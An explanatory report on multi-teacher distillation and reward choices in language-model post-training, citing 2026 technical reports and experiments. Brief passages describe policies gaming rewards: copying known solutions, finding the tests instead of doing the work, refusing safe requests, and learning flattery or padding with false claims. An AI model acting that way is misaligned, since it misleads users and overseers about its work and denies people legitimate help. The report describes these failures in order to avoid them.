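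*Nemotron 3 Super* (Nvidia, April 2026) describes a sequence of stages much like R1's. Nvidia trained the model on verifiable tasks across many environments, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF. Software engineering had its own stage because its slow rollouts would have held up the other tasks.

Many developers now train a separate specialist for each area instead. A student model then learns from all of them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

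1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher for that subject reads the answer and computes its own probability for each token.
3. Each token gets an advantage, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. The algorithm updates the student, making tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is ln 2 = +0.69. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln 0.25 = −1.39. Training on these advantages minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. This is the usual drift penalty with the teacher as the reference model, and it works without any other reward.

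The method avoids adding scores that have no common scale, such as 10 points from a verifier and 1.9 from a reward model. Each reward affects only its own specialist, and the student learns from differences in log-probability whatever the original reward was. The developer still has to decide how many prompts each teacher gets. In one distillation stage, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives 35% of prompts to an agent teacher, 25% to a reasoning teacher, 20% to a teacher trained with RLHF and 15% to a teacher for using visual tools. The remaining 5% go to the model from just before distillation, to keep the student close to it. Nvidia found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.

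*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes how the specialists' rewards differ. For mathematics, programming and logic, the developers combined programmatic checks with a language-model judge. For helpfulness and safety, a language model graded answers against detailed rubrics and reference answers. For coding agents, the reward came from unit tests. Xiaomi can also add an ordinary reward, weighted by a coefficient, to the distillation signal.

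These are some of the results, with the best teacher for each test:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult requests | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
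| BrowseComp, web research | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

Xiaomi writes that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area, but by its own figures the student fell short of the best teacher on four of twelve tests and beat it on the other eight. The student got worse at creative writing, although no teacher had been better at it than the student. On web research, it closed only about a third of the gap with the best teacher.

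*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains why Nvidia added specialist teachers to its training. The company first trained one model on all its environments together, including chat and safety. As the number of environments grew, each contributed only a few samples to a batch, which weakened its training signal and made the subjects hard to balance. Nvidia therefore trained more than ten teachers, distilled them into a student model, trained new teachers from that student and distilled again.

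Some of Nvidia's teachers, including the one for web search, learned mainly from examples. Nvidia trained the software-engineering teacher using GRPO, with hidden tests as the verifier. To stop it from copying the known solution, Nvidia deleted later versions of the code from the training environment and blocked the commands that could download them. The student learns to imitate its teacher, so it could also pick up any exploit the teacher had learned.

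DeepSeek-V4 follows a similar plan, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). It has more than ten teachers, and distillation compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the student wrote. This gives a more exact signal but takes a lot of compute. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven teachers, compares probabilities only for the sampled tokens, and turns off verifier rewards during distillation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation from twelve specialists, including ones for human preference and safety, also without rewards. Its developers accept that this makes the student less likely to surpass its teachers.

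Simpler ways to combine specialists may work nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues on text specialists that share a base model. Well-tuned training on a fixed set of answers matched on-policy distillation there, and merging the models' weights recovered most of the gains. In another cited study, a plain average of the weights closed less than half of the gap to the teachers. In the 2026 paper's own tests on five specialists for images and text, merging closed 67% of the gap, and distillation recovered part of the rest.

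There is also some evidence that separate training works better than mixed training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with numerical answers and problems with more complex answers, such as equations and matrices. Training one model on both kinds gave an average score of 29.9, while training a model on each and averaging their weights gave 33.2. The merged model required two training runs, so it may have used more compute.

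### Changing only the reward

Reports on finished models rarely show what the reward source contributed, because many other things change between stages. Aggarwal and colleagues come closest to isolating its effect. They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy several times with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001, changing only the reward. They used 3,000 problems with answers that a rule-based verifier could check and 3,000 from the same source with answers that it could not. The reward model in the table is the Skywork model that scored highest on RewardBench 2. The figures are average accuracy on the five mathematics competitions.

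| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Answer-matching program | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained judge, 32 billion parameters, no reference answer | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Trained judge, 32 billion parameters, with reference answer | 40.9% | 43.2% |

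On easily checked problems, the policy scored 2.3 points higher when trained with the program than with the reward model. Neither improved the policy much on the other problems. The researchers had picked those because the program couldn't check their answers, so its poor result there was to be expected.

The averages are less precise than they look. On one competition, four of the trained policies scored exactly 33.30%, an odd coincidence for an average over 16 attempts at each problem. Without that competition, the program's lead over the reward model on the easily checked problems grows to 4.5 points.

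The judge's written reasoning does not explain all of its advantage over the reward model. The judge was also four times as large, started from a stronger model and had learned from this policy's own answers. In a comparison that used smaller, untrained judges on the hard-to-check problems, a copy of the policy acting as judge without reference answers brought the average to 38.8%. That was higher than the result with any of the study's three ordinary reward models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge reached only 35.7%, about the same as the Llama-based Skywork model. Writing out a judgement seems to help only if the judge is good enough at the subject.

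Another experiment held the policy and the problems fixed and changed only the verifier. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model that averaged 13.3 on a mixture of mathematics and science tests:

| Verifier | Trained on problems with mostly simple answers | Trained on problems with complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small fine-tuned checker, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.9 | 9.5 |
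| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference for simple answers, but for complex ones the small checker left the policy worse than before training. Its judgments had matched people's 83% of the time on a separate test of difficult comparisons between answers, so accuracy on a fixed test again did not predict how a scorer would perform as a reward.

For open-ended requests, the researchers had no program to include in the comparison, so they used two reward models and a copy of the policy that judged pairs of answers. They trained on 1,000 real user prompts with the policy's reasoning mode on. The starting policy won 37.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length. Training raised this to 43.0% with the Skywork reward model, 38.0% with the Athene reward model and 43.9% with the judge. On creative writing, Athene did best, raising the win rate from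 6.9% to 15.8%, compared with 14.7% for the judge and 8.4% for Skywork. But training on Athene had lowered the average on the hard-to-check mathematics problems from 35.2% to 29.8%. Language models judged the open-ended answers, so these results may not match what people prefer.

### Which reward fits which task

These experiments and the developers' recipes suggest the choices below. The list of failures is also based on the earlier evidence about verifier errors and overoptimisation.

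| Task | Reward that fits | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with short answers | A program that compares the answer with a reference | It rejects correct answers in unexpected forms |
| Mathematics and science with complex answers | A strong language model that compares the answer with a reference | A weak checker can make the policy worse than before |
| Programming | Unit tests | Wrong programs pass when the tests miss a case |
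| Agent tasks with a checkable result | Hidden tests in an environment closed to shortcuts | The policy finds the solution or the tests instead of doing the work |
| Precise instructions, such as a word limit | A program for the constraint, plus a score for quality | Useless answers can meet the constraint |
| Refusing harmful requests | Written propositions with a strong grader, plus a reward model | The policy refuses safe requests |
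| Expert questions with open-ended answers | A rubric with a strong grader and penalties for errors | The policy covers every item but adds padding and false claims |
| Advice, conversation and creative writing | A reward model or a judge that compares answers, for a limited number of steps | The policy learns length, flattery or a favoured style |
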